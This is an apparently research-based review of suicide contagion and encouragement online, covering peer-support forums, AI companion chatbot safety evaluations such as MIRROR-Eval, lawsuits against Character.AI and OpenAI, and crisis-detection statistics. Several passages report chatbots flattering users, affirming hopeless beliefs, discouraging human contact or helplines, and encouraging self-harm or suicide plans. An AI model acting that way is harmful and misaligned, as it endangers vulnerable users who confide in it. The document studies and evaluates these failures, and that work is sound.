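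### Exposed and unexposed users of Supportiv

*Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026), unlike the three reviews, compares people who saw a peer disclose suicidal thoughts with people who did not. It analyses a year of conversations on Supportiv, an American service that puts up to five people with similar problems in a live text chat with a trained moderator. In 2024, about 22,000 visits were to chats in which someone disclosed suicidal thoughts.

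The researchers took users who had not expressed suicidal thoughts themselves but had seen a peer express passive ideation. They matched them with users from other chats who had started with similar levels of distress and a similar topic. A language model, GPT-4o mini, scored the emotion in each message from 1 to 10. Mood improved by similar amounts in both groups:

| Emotion | Users exposed to a peer's disclosure | Users not exposed |
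|---|---|---|
| Depression | −29.3% | −28.5% |
| Loneliness | −25.8% | −26.8% |
| Despair | −23.7% | −23.2% |
| Helplessness | −22.3% | −19.2% |
| Optimism | +32.8% | +33.2% |

Depression and helplessness scores followed significantly different courses in the two groups. The researchers say this was because the exposed users were more distressed at the start, and that the scores had converged by the end.

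The study has several limitations. It covers a single session, whereas research on the news has found delays of three days to a month between a report and a rise in suicides. The researchers tracked mood across the whole chat rather than from the disclosure onward, so if the disclosure came near the end, most of the scores came from before it. They also left out anyone who had written fewer than three messages, which would exclude a person who read the disclosure, felt upset and left.

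The language model could score only what people wrote. Someone who thanks the group and says goodnight will look more cheerful than someone describing their problems, whatever they feel. The analysis of each negative emotion included only chats that began with a fairly high score, and high scores tend to fall anyway. This applies to both groups, so it doesn't explain why they were similar, but it makes the improvement less impressive. All the authors are current or former employees of Supportiv.

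Users who disclosed active ideation left the chat for crisis services, so the study mainly covers exposure to passive ideation with a moderator present. It offers some reassurance that brief exposure in those conditions does no immediate harm, but reading such posts alone every night for a month could have a very different effect.

### When the only other participant is a chatbot

A private conversation with a companion chatbot removes the usual source of contagion, because the user does not read about other users' plans or compete with them. The chatbot also answers every message, so users should have less reason to write something more extreme just to get a reply.

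However, a conversation can make suicide seem normal even when the other participant is a chatbot. The most discussed possibility is a form of mutual rumination, in which user and chatbot keep returning to the same distress and each reply makes the next one darker. Suppose the woman tells her companion that everyone's life would be easier without her. It answers that her exhaustion makes sense and that people have let her down. She takes this as confirmation from someone who understands her and writes something more hopeless. The software then generates its next answer from text that includes both her new message and its own last reply.

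*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of loop "bidirectional belief amplification". A *folie à deux* is a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. The loop requires the chatbot to follow the user's mood and the user to get worse in response.

There is good evidence that chatbots follow users' moods. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) extracted more than 30,000 conversations with companions from screenshots posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. When a user's message was sadder, the reply tended to be sadder too, though this link was half as strong as the one for joy. The chatbots expressed slightly more sadness than the users did, but also more joy and optimism, so they were not simply reflecting despair. People tend to share unusual exchanges, and the typical screenshot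 showed only five turns, so the study can't show what happens to someone over weeks.

In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested longer exchanges. They had a language model play nine people with problems such as depression or an eating disorder, and connected it to paid Replika accounts. About 91% of Replika's replies supported or mirrored what the simulated person had said, and fewer than 5% changed direction or set a boundary.

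Replika did well when the simulated users with depression talked about suicide directly. A second language model rated its replies and found none of those about active ideation harmful, and only 6% of those about passive ideation. But when the same users talked about withdrawing from other people, the second model rated 47% of Replika's replies harmful. In one of them, Replika wrote, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." Each percentage appears to be based on only about 32 replies, so the exact figures are uncertain.

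The contrast matters because, in the interpersonal theory, feeling cut off from others is one of the two sources of the desire to die. A companion could respond safely to every mention of suicide and still make a user feel more cut off. Other apps may do worse. When Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.AI, 36% of replies were harmful, compared with 15% for Replika. The results date from May 2026 at the latest, and both companies may have changed their software since.

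Evidence that users become more hopeless in response is much weaker. In 300 simulated ten-turn conversations, Dohnány and colleagues found that a more paranoid user made the chatbot more paranoid, and a more paranoid chatbot did the same to the user. But the conversations were about a worrying incident at work, not about hopelessness, and GPT-4o mini played both parts. A real person might have lost interest, disagreed or ended the conversation.

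*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from the chat histories of 19 people. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, meaning they flattered users or agreed with them too readily. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots often acknowledged these feelings, but in a few cases they encouraged self-harm (discussed in the next section). The researchers chose these histories because the users had come to harm and showed delusional thinking, so the study can't show how common delusional spirals are or whether sycophancy caused them.

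The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues covers a broader group. Three quarters of respondents had encountered sycophancy, which was more closely associated with bad outcomes than any other chatbot behaviour in the survey. But people who used AI for support more often were no more likely to report the harmful responses described earlier, such as being discouraged from talking to others. This is some evidence against the idea that every additional conversation adds to the danger, although people who had bad experiences may have cut down their use.

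Mutual rumination could explain the increase in signs of suicidal ideation that Yuan and colleagues found among Replika users, but so could bereavements that users didn't mention. A convincing test would track users' hopelessness and chat transcripts over several months and check whether the chatbot's replies predicted the next change in mood.

### Characters, communities and shared models

On Character.AI, many people can talk to the same user-made companion character. If its creator gives it a hopeless outlook, it could affect each of them much as a suicidal peer would. Users can also pick a character who resembles them, which should make them more likely to identify with it.

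None of the studies described here tested whether a chatbot character can influence users in this way. The effect may be weaker with a fictional character, since Domaradzki found that media coverage of real celebrities' suicides had the most influence. But someone who has talked to a character every day for a year may not respond to it as fiction. The Papageno effect may also be harder to reproduce, because the evidence for it concerns people who actually recovered, and a character can only invent a recovery or repeat someone else's.

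Companion users also talk to one another on ordinary forums, where contagion between people is possible. Chu and colleagues found that humour was the most common theme in Reddit users' replies to screenshots of harmful chatbot output. They argue that the jokes make toxic relationships with chatbots seem normal. However, self-harm was much rarer in the screenshots than harassment, violence or sexual content, so the study is not evidence that suicidal thinking spreads through these communities. Members can also correct one another. In the discussions Huang and colleagues studied, some replies endorsed a person's reliance on AI for emotional support, while others challenged it.

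A harmful forum reply affects whoever reads the thread before a moderator removes it, but a fault that a model acquires in training can appear in any conversation, so it could reach far more people. Dohnány and colleagues explain how training can make a chatbot sycophantic. Companies ask people to rate its replies, then adjust the model to produce more of what they rated highly. Because people like to hear that they are right, the model learns to agree with them.

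Dohnány and colleagues put ChatGPT's audience at 700 million people a week in 2025. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be about a million of those people. If a fault led to a dangerous reply for one in a thousand of them, it would affect about 1,000 people a week. The one-in-a-thousand rate is hypothetical, and the studies described here do not measure the real rate.

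This would resemble the badly run institution, where a shared cause harms many people separately. It would not be contagion, because the users would not influence one another. The harm could also be very hard to notice. People usually recognise a cluster because the deaths happen near one another, and the New Zealand cluster was hard to spot just because the young people went to different schools. Users of the same model may live in different countries, and most of the evidence connecting them would be in the company's records. If the company found the fault, it could correct it for everyone at once, which no forum moderator can do.

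## Encouragement of suicide and self-harm

Some people respond to a suicidal post by encouraging the writer to attempt suicide. Support communities such as SuicideWatch forbid this, so researchers have mostly studied it on loosely moderated forums and on sites that promote suicide.

### One thread in Sweden

*Case study of posts before and after a suicide* (Westerlund, Hadlaczky and Wasserman, 2015) analysed a thread on a large Swedish discussion forum known for defending free speech. A 21-year-old man wrote there that he had decided to end his life, and died a little over an hour later.

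In that hour, other members posted 21 replies. Seven encouraged him, and two more dared him to prove he was serious by accusing him of faking. Another seven, from three members, tried to talk him out of it or asked about his life. The paper's summary says that nearly half of the messages encouraged suicide, which is true only if the two dares count as encouragement and the man's own posts are left out.

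The supportive replies seem to have affected him. He wrote that he was starting to change his mind and therefore had to hurry. Westerlund and colleagues see this as the ambivalence typical of a suicidal crisis, which gives other people time to help. Some members worked out where he was and called the emergency services, who arrived too late. The moderator had written in the thread that people who want to die should be allowed to, and closed it about five and a half hours after it began.

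The case shows how quickly encouragement can appear, even on a forum that does not exist to promote suicide, and that members who want to help may be unable to stop the others when the moderator does not support them. A single case cannot show whether the man would have lived if nobody had encouraged him, since he had announced his decision before anyone replied.

### Searches and deaths across the United States

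*Association Between Prosuicide Website Searches Through Google and Suicide Death*, by Kelsall, Gimbrone and colleagues (2024), is a population-level study comparing monthly Google searches for pro-suicide websites from 2010 to 2021 with the number of suicides in the same month and the following three months. The researchers define pro-suicide websites as those that promote or facilitate suicide, for example by defending a right to end one's life or sharing information about methods.

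In the main analysis, searches were not significantly associated with total suicides among people aged 10 to 24. When searches were higher, deaths by two methods were also higher, but deaths by a third were lower in the following months. Kelsall and colleagues suggest that the sites may influence which method people choose, and so whether they survive, more than how many people attempt suicide.

Among adults aged 25 to 64, the risk of suicide was 10% higher a month after searches reached 9 per 10 million than a month after there were none (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%). The team repeated the analysis with an ARIMA model, which removes the trends and seasonal patterns in each series before comparing them. The association for adults disappeared, and a new one appeared between searches and total suicides among young people in the same month. Because the results depend so much on the choice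 of model, they are weak evidence that the sites cause deaths.

Even a consistent association could arise either because the sites lead people to act or because more people look for them when more people are already suicidal. General searches about suicide did not follow the same pattern, which is some evidence against the second explanation. But Google's figures do not identify who searched, so the study can't show that the people who died had visited the sites.

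### Young people who see such sites repeatedly

Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and Banyard (2026), in *Trajectories of Persistent Exposure to Self-Harm–Encouraging Websites and Subsequent Mental Health Outcomes*, surveyed 2,197 Americans aged 13 to 22 twice, about a year apart, and asked whether they had seen websites that encouraged suicide, self-injury or extreme weight control. Of the participants, 407 (18.5%) said yes both times.

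The researchers looked only at people who had not reported a given problem in the first survey, to see who developed it later. They adjusted for differences such as age, sex and earlier symptoms of depression or anxiety.

| Reported in the second survey | No exposure | Exposure in both surveys | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 21.3% | 33.4% | 1.88 (1.24 to 2.86) |
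| Self-injury | 10.2% | 25.7% | 3.14 (2.05 to 4.80) |

The exposed group was about 1.6 times as likely to have suicidal thoughts as the unexposed group. The odds ratio is higher, at 1.88, because odds ratios exaggerate differences in likelihood when an outcome is common.

Although the study followed people over time, it only partly establishes whether exposure or suicidal thoughts came first. The second survey measured both the later exposure and the suicidal thoughts, so some people may have become suicidal first and looked for the sites afterwards. People who reported exposure only in the first survey did not have a significantly higher risk, although there were just 176 of them. The question about suicidal thoughts covered only the previous two weeks, so someone who answered no the first time might have had such thoughts a month earlier.

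The odds ratio of 1.88 is also not specific to sites that encourage suicide. In the first survey, 427 people had seen sites that encouraged extreme weight control and 230 had seen sites that encouraged suicide. When Mitchell and colleagues analysed the suicide sites separately, they found a strong link with later self-injury but no significant link with later suicidal thoughts. They describe these separate analyses as exploratory.

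The reasons people gave for visiting these sites may matter as much as the content. People who had wanted privacy, or who knew nobody offline who could answer their questions, were more likely to report exposure again a year later, while those who had found a site by accident were much less likely to. People give similar reasons for confiding in chatbots, so some of these young people may take the same questions to a companion chatbot.

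### Why people encourage suicide

Many people who reply to a suicidal post don't believe it. One member of the Swedish forum wrote afterwards that trolls, who post provocative messages to get a reaction, had made such threads hard to believe. Of the 470 later posts that discussed whether the death was real, 10% still called it fake. Some people also believe the myth that anyone who talks about suicide will not do it. People who think a threat is empty may see no harm in daring the person to carry it out.

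Others may be following a group norm. Of 95 posts about whether anyone could have prevented the death, 38% said other people could not or should not interfere. Westerlund and colleagues think the moderator's similar view may have discouraged members who wanted to help. The norm is probably stronger on pro-suicide sites, where it is what brings people together. A member there may encourage someone's suicide and feel that doing so is respectful or kind.

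Some posts are hard to read as anything but malicious, though a written post rarely reveals its author's motive. After the death, 24% of the posts that expressed an attitude to it called it exciting, interesting or funny, but the researchers think some of the joking came from discomfort with a taboo subject.

Moderators need to respond differently depending on why a member encourages suicide or self-harm. A member who doubts the threat may stop once a moderator treats it as real. One who believes that nobody should interfere probably won't, and a malicious member may have to be removed.

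### Why a chatbot might encourage it

A chatbot can encourage suicide without any of these motives, simply by agreeing with the user. Suppose the 24-year-old woman tells her companion that everyone would have an easier time without her. The chatbot can acknowledge her feelings by saying she sounds worn out, but if it says her family would be relieved, it accepts her belief as fact. If she then mentions a suicide plan and the chatbot keeps agreeing, it will endorse the plan.

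On a forum, another member could object at this point. Varadarajan and colleagues found a link between sycophancy and bad outcomes, which is consistent with this danger but doesn't show that agreement led anyone to attempt suicide.

Staying in character is another possible cause. Companion apps generate replies that suit a character and a story, and the character may be cruel, hopeless or drawn to death. A companion may respond to a user's real disclosure as if it were part of the fiction, much as a forum member may dismiss a real threat as trolling.

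In late 2024, the journalist Harrison Dupré, in *After Teen’s Suicide, Character.AI Is Still Hosting Dozens of Suicide-Themed Chatbots*, described characters that encouraged suicide or self-harm. One took part in a romantic fantasy about dying together, even after the tester claimed to be 15. Another, presented in its profile as an expert in crisis intervention, resisted a request for a helpline and asked why the user needed other humans. These were a reporter's tests of characters chosen for their suicide theme, and Character.AI has since changed its service.

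Training on people's ratings can make a chatbot sycophantic, which may add to the problem. Someone in despair may prefer a reply that accepts their hopelessness to one that questions it. This is a plausible explanation of encouragement, but the studies described here do not trace any particular harmful reply to such training.

In the real users' chat histories that Moore and colleagues analysed, chatbots encouraged self-harm in a few cases. Neither those histories nor simulated conversations can show how often this happens, but simulations let researchers test several chatbots on the same kind of crisis.

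### MIRROR-Eval

MIRROR-Eval is the largest such comparison described here. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports 960 simulated conversations of 20 turns each. Most of the team work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency.

A language model, Gemma 3 27B, played six people in distress, from a girl of 13 to a widow of 68. Each appeared in two versions, one with passive suicidal thoughts and one with an explicit plan. The model held ten conversations in each version with each of eight chatbot configurations:

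- Character.AI's default model playing three characters, called Best Friend, Bully Cheerleader and Therapist
- Replika
- the general-purpose chatbots Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5

Another model, GPT-5.4, checked every reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour and seven kinds of protective behaviour. The harmful kinds included affirming a hopeless belief, shaming the user, presenting suicide as peaceful, helping with a plan and giving information about methods. A reply could receive several harmful flags, so the results count instances of harmful behaviour, not harmful replies.

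The four companion configurations averaged 15.1 harmful flags per conversation, compared with 5.0 for the general-purpose chatbots.

| Chatbot | Flags per conversation, passive thoughts | Flags per conversation, explicit plan | Conversations with five or more flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, Best Friend | 11 | 21 | 85% |
| Character.AI, Bully Cheerleader | 15 | 20 | 87% |
| Character.AI, Therapist | 12 | 18 | 93% |
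| Replika | 6 | 18 | 77% |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 15 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 4 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Under 2 | Under 2 | 10% |

The average for general-purpose chatbots hides a large difference between them. Grok 4.3 averaged 12 flags, about the same as Replika, while the other three together averaged about three. Whether a product was a companion app or a general-purpose chatbot was therefore a poor guide to its safety. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 received at least one harmful flag in almost half of their conversations.

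### What changed when the user had a plan

The companion configurations averaged about 11 flags when the simulated person had passive thoughts and about 19 when they had a plan. Some of the added flags were for the most dangerous behaviours, which were rare when the person had only passive thoughts. Of the 240 companion conversations about a plan, 170 (71%) included at least one reply that glorified or normalised suicide, moved the plan forward or gave information about methods.

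In one conversation, the widow said she was about to act, and Replika answered as if she were going to bed. In another, Character.AI's Best Friend retold a man's plan as though narrating a novel. A content filter interrupted that conversation after 18 turns, but the narration then resumed.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when the user had a plan than when the user had passive thoughts, possibly because developers have concentrated on explicit statements of intent. In the passive version, most of GPT-5.5's flags were for putting itself in the place of human relationships or speaking badly of the people in the user's life. GPT-5.5 gave no information about methods in either version.

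The 24-year-old woman most resembles the simulated 26-year-old. When the simulated woman had passive suicidal thoughts, her conversations with the companion configurations averaged about 14 harmful flags, more than those of any of the other five simulated people. She was the only one whose conversations had fewer flags when she had a plan. Among the simulated people with a plan, the widow had the most flags per conversation, about 29, compared with 16 for the 13-year-old girl. These results give no reason to think that only teenagers are at risk, although the lawsuits have drawn most attention to them.

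### Agreement, character and recognition

Because the three Character.AI characters ran on the same model, comparing them shows how the character affects the responses. When the simulated person had passive thoughts, the bully shamed them almost five times per conversation, while the friend hardly ever did. But when the person had a plan, the friend was flagged for harm slightly more often than the bully.

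The friend character did harm by agreeing with the person. When the person had a plan, it affirmed harmful beliefs about four times per conversation, roughly twice as often as the bully did. It was also the most likely of the eight configurations to help with the plan or give information about methods. A company that screened only for hostile replies would miss most of this. The comparison supports the idea that agreement can do harm, but the two characters also differed in other ways.

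Grok often recognised that a user was in crisis and still gave harmful replies. The judge rated it as recognising the crisis in 85% of conversations, yet 83% of its conversations had five or more flags for harm. It told the widow that her wish to die was "honest, not bad". It gave the 13-year-old girl crisis line numbers and told her in the same reply that she was allowed to wish she could vanish. A benchmark that checked only for a referral would have passed that reply.

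Liao and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether the failures came from training, the instructions a company gives its model, or another part of the product.

### How far to trust the results

The study's results depend heavily on GPT-5.4's ratings of the conversations. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour but did not rate the conversations themselves, so there is no human check on how well GPT-5.4 applied the definitions. The model may also have been more likely to flag harmful behaviour when people talked explicitly about a plan, which would exaggerate the rise.

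Nearly half of the rise came from one category, substituting for professional care. A chatbot gets this flag if it claims to replace a professional or discourages the user from seeking help. Only four of the six experts agreed with the category's original definition, though the researchers revised their definitions after the review. The increase in replies that helped with a plan or gave information about methods does not depend on this category.

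GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both come from OpenAI, so the judge might have favoured replies similar to its own. That can't explain the whole ranking, because Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had the fewest flags.

The simulated users are another weakness. Their instructions set out how the crisis should escalate, whereas a real person might calm down, get annoyed or close the app. Each message also depended on the conversation so far, so one bad reply could draw out a darker message and create more opportunities for bad replies. All six simulated users had Singaporean backgrounds, and some wrote in Singlish, the local form of English, which the chatbots may handle less well.

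By contrast, in the study described in the previous section, Juneja and Lomidze found none of Replika's replies about active ideation harmful. They used different simulated people, a different judge and far fewer replies about suicide. Neither study can show how often real users receive harmful replies. Large differences between chatbots within one study are more informative than the absolute numbers.

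The results also describe the products only as they were between May and July 2026. By December, newer models had overtaken at least three of the four general-purpose ones. OpenAI's leading model was GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's was Gemini 4 and Anthropic's was Claude Fable 5.2. Grok 4.8 was in development in November. MIRROR-Eval tested none of these newer models, and its results may not apply to them. Companion apps are even harder to track because their companies often change the underlying model without announcing it.

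### The cases against Character.AI

Several families say a chatbot contributed to the death of someone they loved. A legal complaint gives one side's account and may quote only the worst messages from months of conversation. In *ai chatbot lawsuits*, Moen (2026) reviewed the court record and found that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

The best-known case is a lawsuit that Megan Garcia filed in Florida in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that Character.AI's app had caused his death, and sued the company, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all her claims, and that the app was not a product under product liability law. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

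In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed the claims against Alphabet and the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, but allowed most of the others to proceed. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also held that the app was a product for claims about its defects, such as the alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

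That distinction matters for encouragement, which consists of words. A family might succeed with a claim about missing age checks and still be unable to hold the company responsible for what its chatbot wrote. The court never decided the question, because the parties agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle. Garcia's case was dismissed with prejudice on 15 October 2026, so she cannot bring the same claims again. The settlement terms are not on the public docket.

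Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants had settled four other cases. According to Moen, three other family suits ended with prejudice in October 2026, including one that Colorado parents had brought over their 13-year-old. A settlement does not establish whether the allegations were true.

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November, partly in response to regulators' questions (Fortune, 2025). The Kentucky Attorney General has since sued the company, alleging that it lacked effective age verification and adequate content filtering, and that the new restriction was not a complete ban.

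A less redacted version of the Kentucky complaint, made public in October 2026, alleges that in 2025 characters encouraged users, some of them children, to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behaviour and noted that the company had since added safety measures. Because the test came a year later, it is weak evidence about how the earlier version behaved.

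On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection. It owed more than $50 million and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The court approved rules for a sale on 4 November, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A group of state attorneys general asked the court to address the protection of minors and users' privacy before the company could sell its data. Another company may therefore acquire the records of what people confided to a character.

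### The cases against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine's lawsuit against OpenAI most directly raises the question of what a company knew. They sued in San Francisco in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in his family. It also alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the company did not step in.

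OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It said that the boy had broken its terms of use, that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Parts of both accounts could be true. A chatbot can refer someone to a crisis line and still say something dangerous, as Grok did in its reply to the simulated girl. If the allegation about the flags is correct, the software detected the danger, and the failure came afterward. The equivalent on a forum would be a moderator who received hundreds of reports about one member's posts and did not write to that member. But a flag is a score that software assigns, so it does not show that any employee read the messages.

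More suits followed in 2026. In June, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, 2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents people suing AI companies, announced three more cases, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes another case, in which the user survived. He claims that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. His account resembles the loop of mutual reinforcement that Dohnány and colleagues describe, but it is for the court to decide whether that happened in this case.

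States have also sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, beginning with Florida in June 2026. At least six more sued on 14 October, and by 25 October no court had ruled on any of these suits, according to Moen. If one of the cases against OpenAI reaches trial, the evidence may show what the company's software detected and whether anyone there saw it.

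## Detecting crisis messages

The Raines allege that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of their son's messages and that the company did not step in. A crisis message can also go unnoticed. Large forums receive more posts than their moderators can read closely, and employees of chatbot companies see very few conversations, so both kinds of service use software to look for crisis signals. On forums, the software usually does triage, sorting messages by how urgently a person needs to read and answer them.

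### ReachOut's four labels

ReachOut is an Australian mental health service with a forum for people aged 14 to 25. Staff and trained young volunteers moderate it. In August 2016 the forum introduced software that gives every new message one of four labels, which Milne, McCabe and Calvo (2019), in *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage*, describe as follows:

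- **Green:** other members can deal with the message without a moderator.
- **Amber:** the message is important but not urgent. A moderator waits to see whether other members answer and steps in if they don't.
- **Red:** a moderator should reply as soon as possible, probably because the writer is in distress or the message could upset readers.
- **Crisis:** the writer, or someone they know, is at risk of harm. A moderator should reply as soon as possible and follow the emergency procedure if necessary.

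A sidebar on the forum lists the amber, red and crisis messages that no moderator has answered.

Three people independently labelled 1,227 ReachOut messages, 947 to train the software and 280 to test it. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.706, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They applied the same four definitions but sometimes disagreed about how urgent a message was, which limits how well any software can score against their labels.

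Two measures matter most for a system like this. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real cases that the software flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are real cases. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

F1 is low if either precision or sensitivity is low. Software that flagged every message would have perfect sensitivity, but if only one message in ten were a real case, its F1 would be 0.18.

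ReachOut's software scored 0.84 at separating messages that needed a moderator's attention from green ones, but only 0.60 at separating red and crisis messages from the rest. If precision and sensitivity were equal, the second score would mean that the software missed four in ten urgent messages and that four in ten of the messages it called urgent were not. Milne and colleagues consider the first distinction more important, because an urgent message labeled amber still appears in the sidebar.

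They then compared moderators' behaviour before the launch, in the first months after it, and after all the moderators had received training:

| Label | Median time to a moderator's reply, before launch | After launch | After training | Share answered by a moderator, before launch | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 2 h 23 min | 47 min | 29 min | 80.6% | 81.6% |
| Red | 2 h 10 min | 42 min | 26 min | 75.8% | 80.1% |
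| Amber | 2 h 9 min | 33 min | 30 min | 65.2% | 60.2% |
| Green | 38 min | 22 min | 33 min | 33.6% | 44.1% |

The median time for crisis messages fell by 80%, but it is unclear how much triage contributed. According to the paper's abstract, triage made no significant contribution for crisis messages after a regression accounted for how busy the forum was and how many moderators were active. The results section, however, reports a significant effect of the study period in the same regression, although a follow-up comparison missed the study's strict threshold (P = 0.007, against a cut-off of 0.004). Only 37 crisis messages were posted between the launch and the training, so the comparison had little statistical power.

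Triage probably sped up replies to crisis messages, although the study can't show by how much. The number of moderators online was the best predictor of a fast reply, and new volunteers joined at about the time of the training, but most of the improvement came before the volunteers arrived.

The medians also leave out messages that no moderator answered. After the training, moderators still did not answer 59 of the 320 crisis messages, though trainees or other members may have replied to some of them. The software assigned all the labels, so any crisis it marked green is missing from the crisis row.

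Milne and colleagues worry that moderators who rely on the sidebar may stop looking for urgent posts elsewhere, so they tuned the software to favour sensitivity over precision and gave ordinary members a way to add urgent posts to the list.

### A flag followed by a question

On Supportiv, the American service with moderated live group chats, a moderator is already in the room. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support*, which also contains the comparison of users who did and did not see a peer's disclosure, describes how detection works there:

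1. A classifier, a small language model that sorts text into categories, checks each message for suicide risk. Experts trained it on thousands of labelled chat messages, concentrating on those it was least certain about.
2. If the classifier flags a message, the moderator decides whether to ask, "Do you want to kill yourself right now?" Moderators can also ask this without a flag.
3. Someone who has talked about suicide but answers no counts as having passive ideation. Someone who answers yes counts as having active ideation. If the answer is unclear, the moderator asks whether the person can commit to staying safe for the next 24 hours, and treats a refusal as active ideation too.
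4. People with active ideation leave the group chat for a page with links to crisis lines and emergency services.

In 2024, moderators identified 8,929 cases of passive ideation and 5,472 of active ideation. They began the questions an average of 71 seconds after the flag in active cases and 80 seconds in passive ones. The crisis page followed an average of 245 seconds after the last question, but the standard deviation was 557 seconds, so some people waited much longer. The researchers explain that moderators and other members often kept talking with the person during this time.

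These times are much shorter than ReachOut's 29 minutes, mainly because a live chat has a moderator present, whereas a forum post may wait until one logs in.

The study compares the classifier's flags with the moderators' decisions:

| | Moderator identified suicidal thoughts | Moderator did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flagged | 12,602 | 14,735 | 27,337 |
| Classifier did not flag | 1,799 | 140,666 | 142,465 |
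| Total | 14,401 | 155,401 | 169,802 |

The total is 621 higher than the 169,181 chats in the study, perhaps because some chats contained more than one case. Three measures follow from the table:

- Sensitivity is 12,602 ÷ 14,401, or 87.5%.
- Specificity, the share of harmless cases that the classifier left unflagged, is 140,666 ÷ 155,401, or 90.5%.
- Precision is 12,602 ÷ 27,337, or 46.1%.

More than half of the flags were therefore false alarms. Supportiv deliberately accepted this, because missing a suicidal person is far worse than asking someone an unnecessary question. Its broad idea of what counts as a warning may also have lowered precision. The company's examples of passive ideation include "I hate my life", which does not express a wish to be dead, the first item on the Columbia scale.

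The sensitivity figure is probably too high. The study treats the moderators' decisions as correct, but the moderators had seen the classifier's flags. A flag may have prompted a moderator to ask a question they would not otherwise have asked, and the answer then confirmed the flag. If the classifier and the moderator both missed a suicidal person, the chat counts as a true negative. The researchers checked the classifications with another language model, GPT-4o mini, and say that disagreements with the moderators were rare, but that model had only the same text.

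Some correct flags also came too late to be useful. The classifier flagged the danger before the moderator acted in 81% of active cases and 78% of passive ones. If those percentages refer to all cases, it gave an early warning in about 79%, compared with the 87.5% it flagged at some point.

Suicidal thoughts came up in 3.19% of the 449,946 user visits. The abstract incorrectly gives this figure as the share of live chats, each of which had several visitors. The share of chats would be about 8.5% if no chat contained more than one case. The difference matters because the precision of any detector depends on how common real cases are.

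### When real cases are rare

Suicidal thoughts are much rarer in conversations with a general-purpose chatbot. The 0.15% estimate mentioned earlier comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and is a share of users active in a given week. The company also estimates that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It calls both figures initial estimates and warns that small differences in measurement can change them considerably.

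Bayes' theorem shows how a detector as accurate as Supportiv's would perform at that rate. If *p* is the share of people in crisis, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, then:

precision = (*s* × *p*) ÷ [(*s* × *p*) + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*)]

0.15% of a million users is 1,500 people. With a sensitivity of 87.5%, the detector would flag about 1,313 of them and miss 187. It would also flag 9.5% of the other 998,500 people, or about 95,000. Precision would be 1,313 ÷ (1,313 + 95,000), or about 1.4%. That means about one flag in 73 would be a real case, compared with nearly half of Supportiv's flags.

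To match Supportiv's 46% precision without losing sensitivity, the detector could raise only about 1,535 false flags per million users. Its specificity would have to reach about 99.85%, which means cutting the share of harmless users it flags from 9.5% to about 0.15%, roughly a 60-fold reduction.

This is an illustration, not an estimate of how well ChatGPT's detection works. OpenAI's 0.15% refers to users in a week, while Supportiv's table refers to chats. Someone who writes to ChatGPT all week gives a detector many more chances both to catch a real crisis and to raise a false alarm. The 0.15% covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while most of Supportiv's cases were passive. Supportiv's users had come because they were struggling, so even their harmless messages probably looked more like a crisis than a request for a recipe does. The same classifier might therefore have a higher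 specificity on ChatGPT.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that finding a useful share of the real cases still means tolerating some false positives. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

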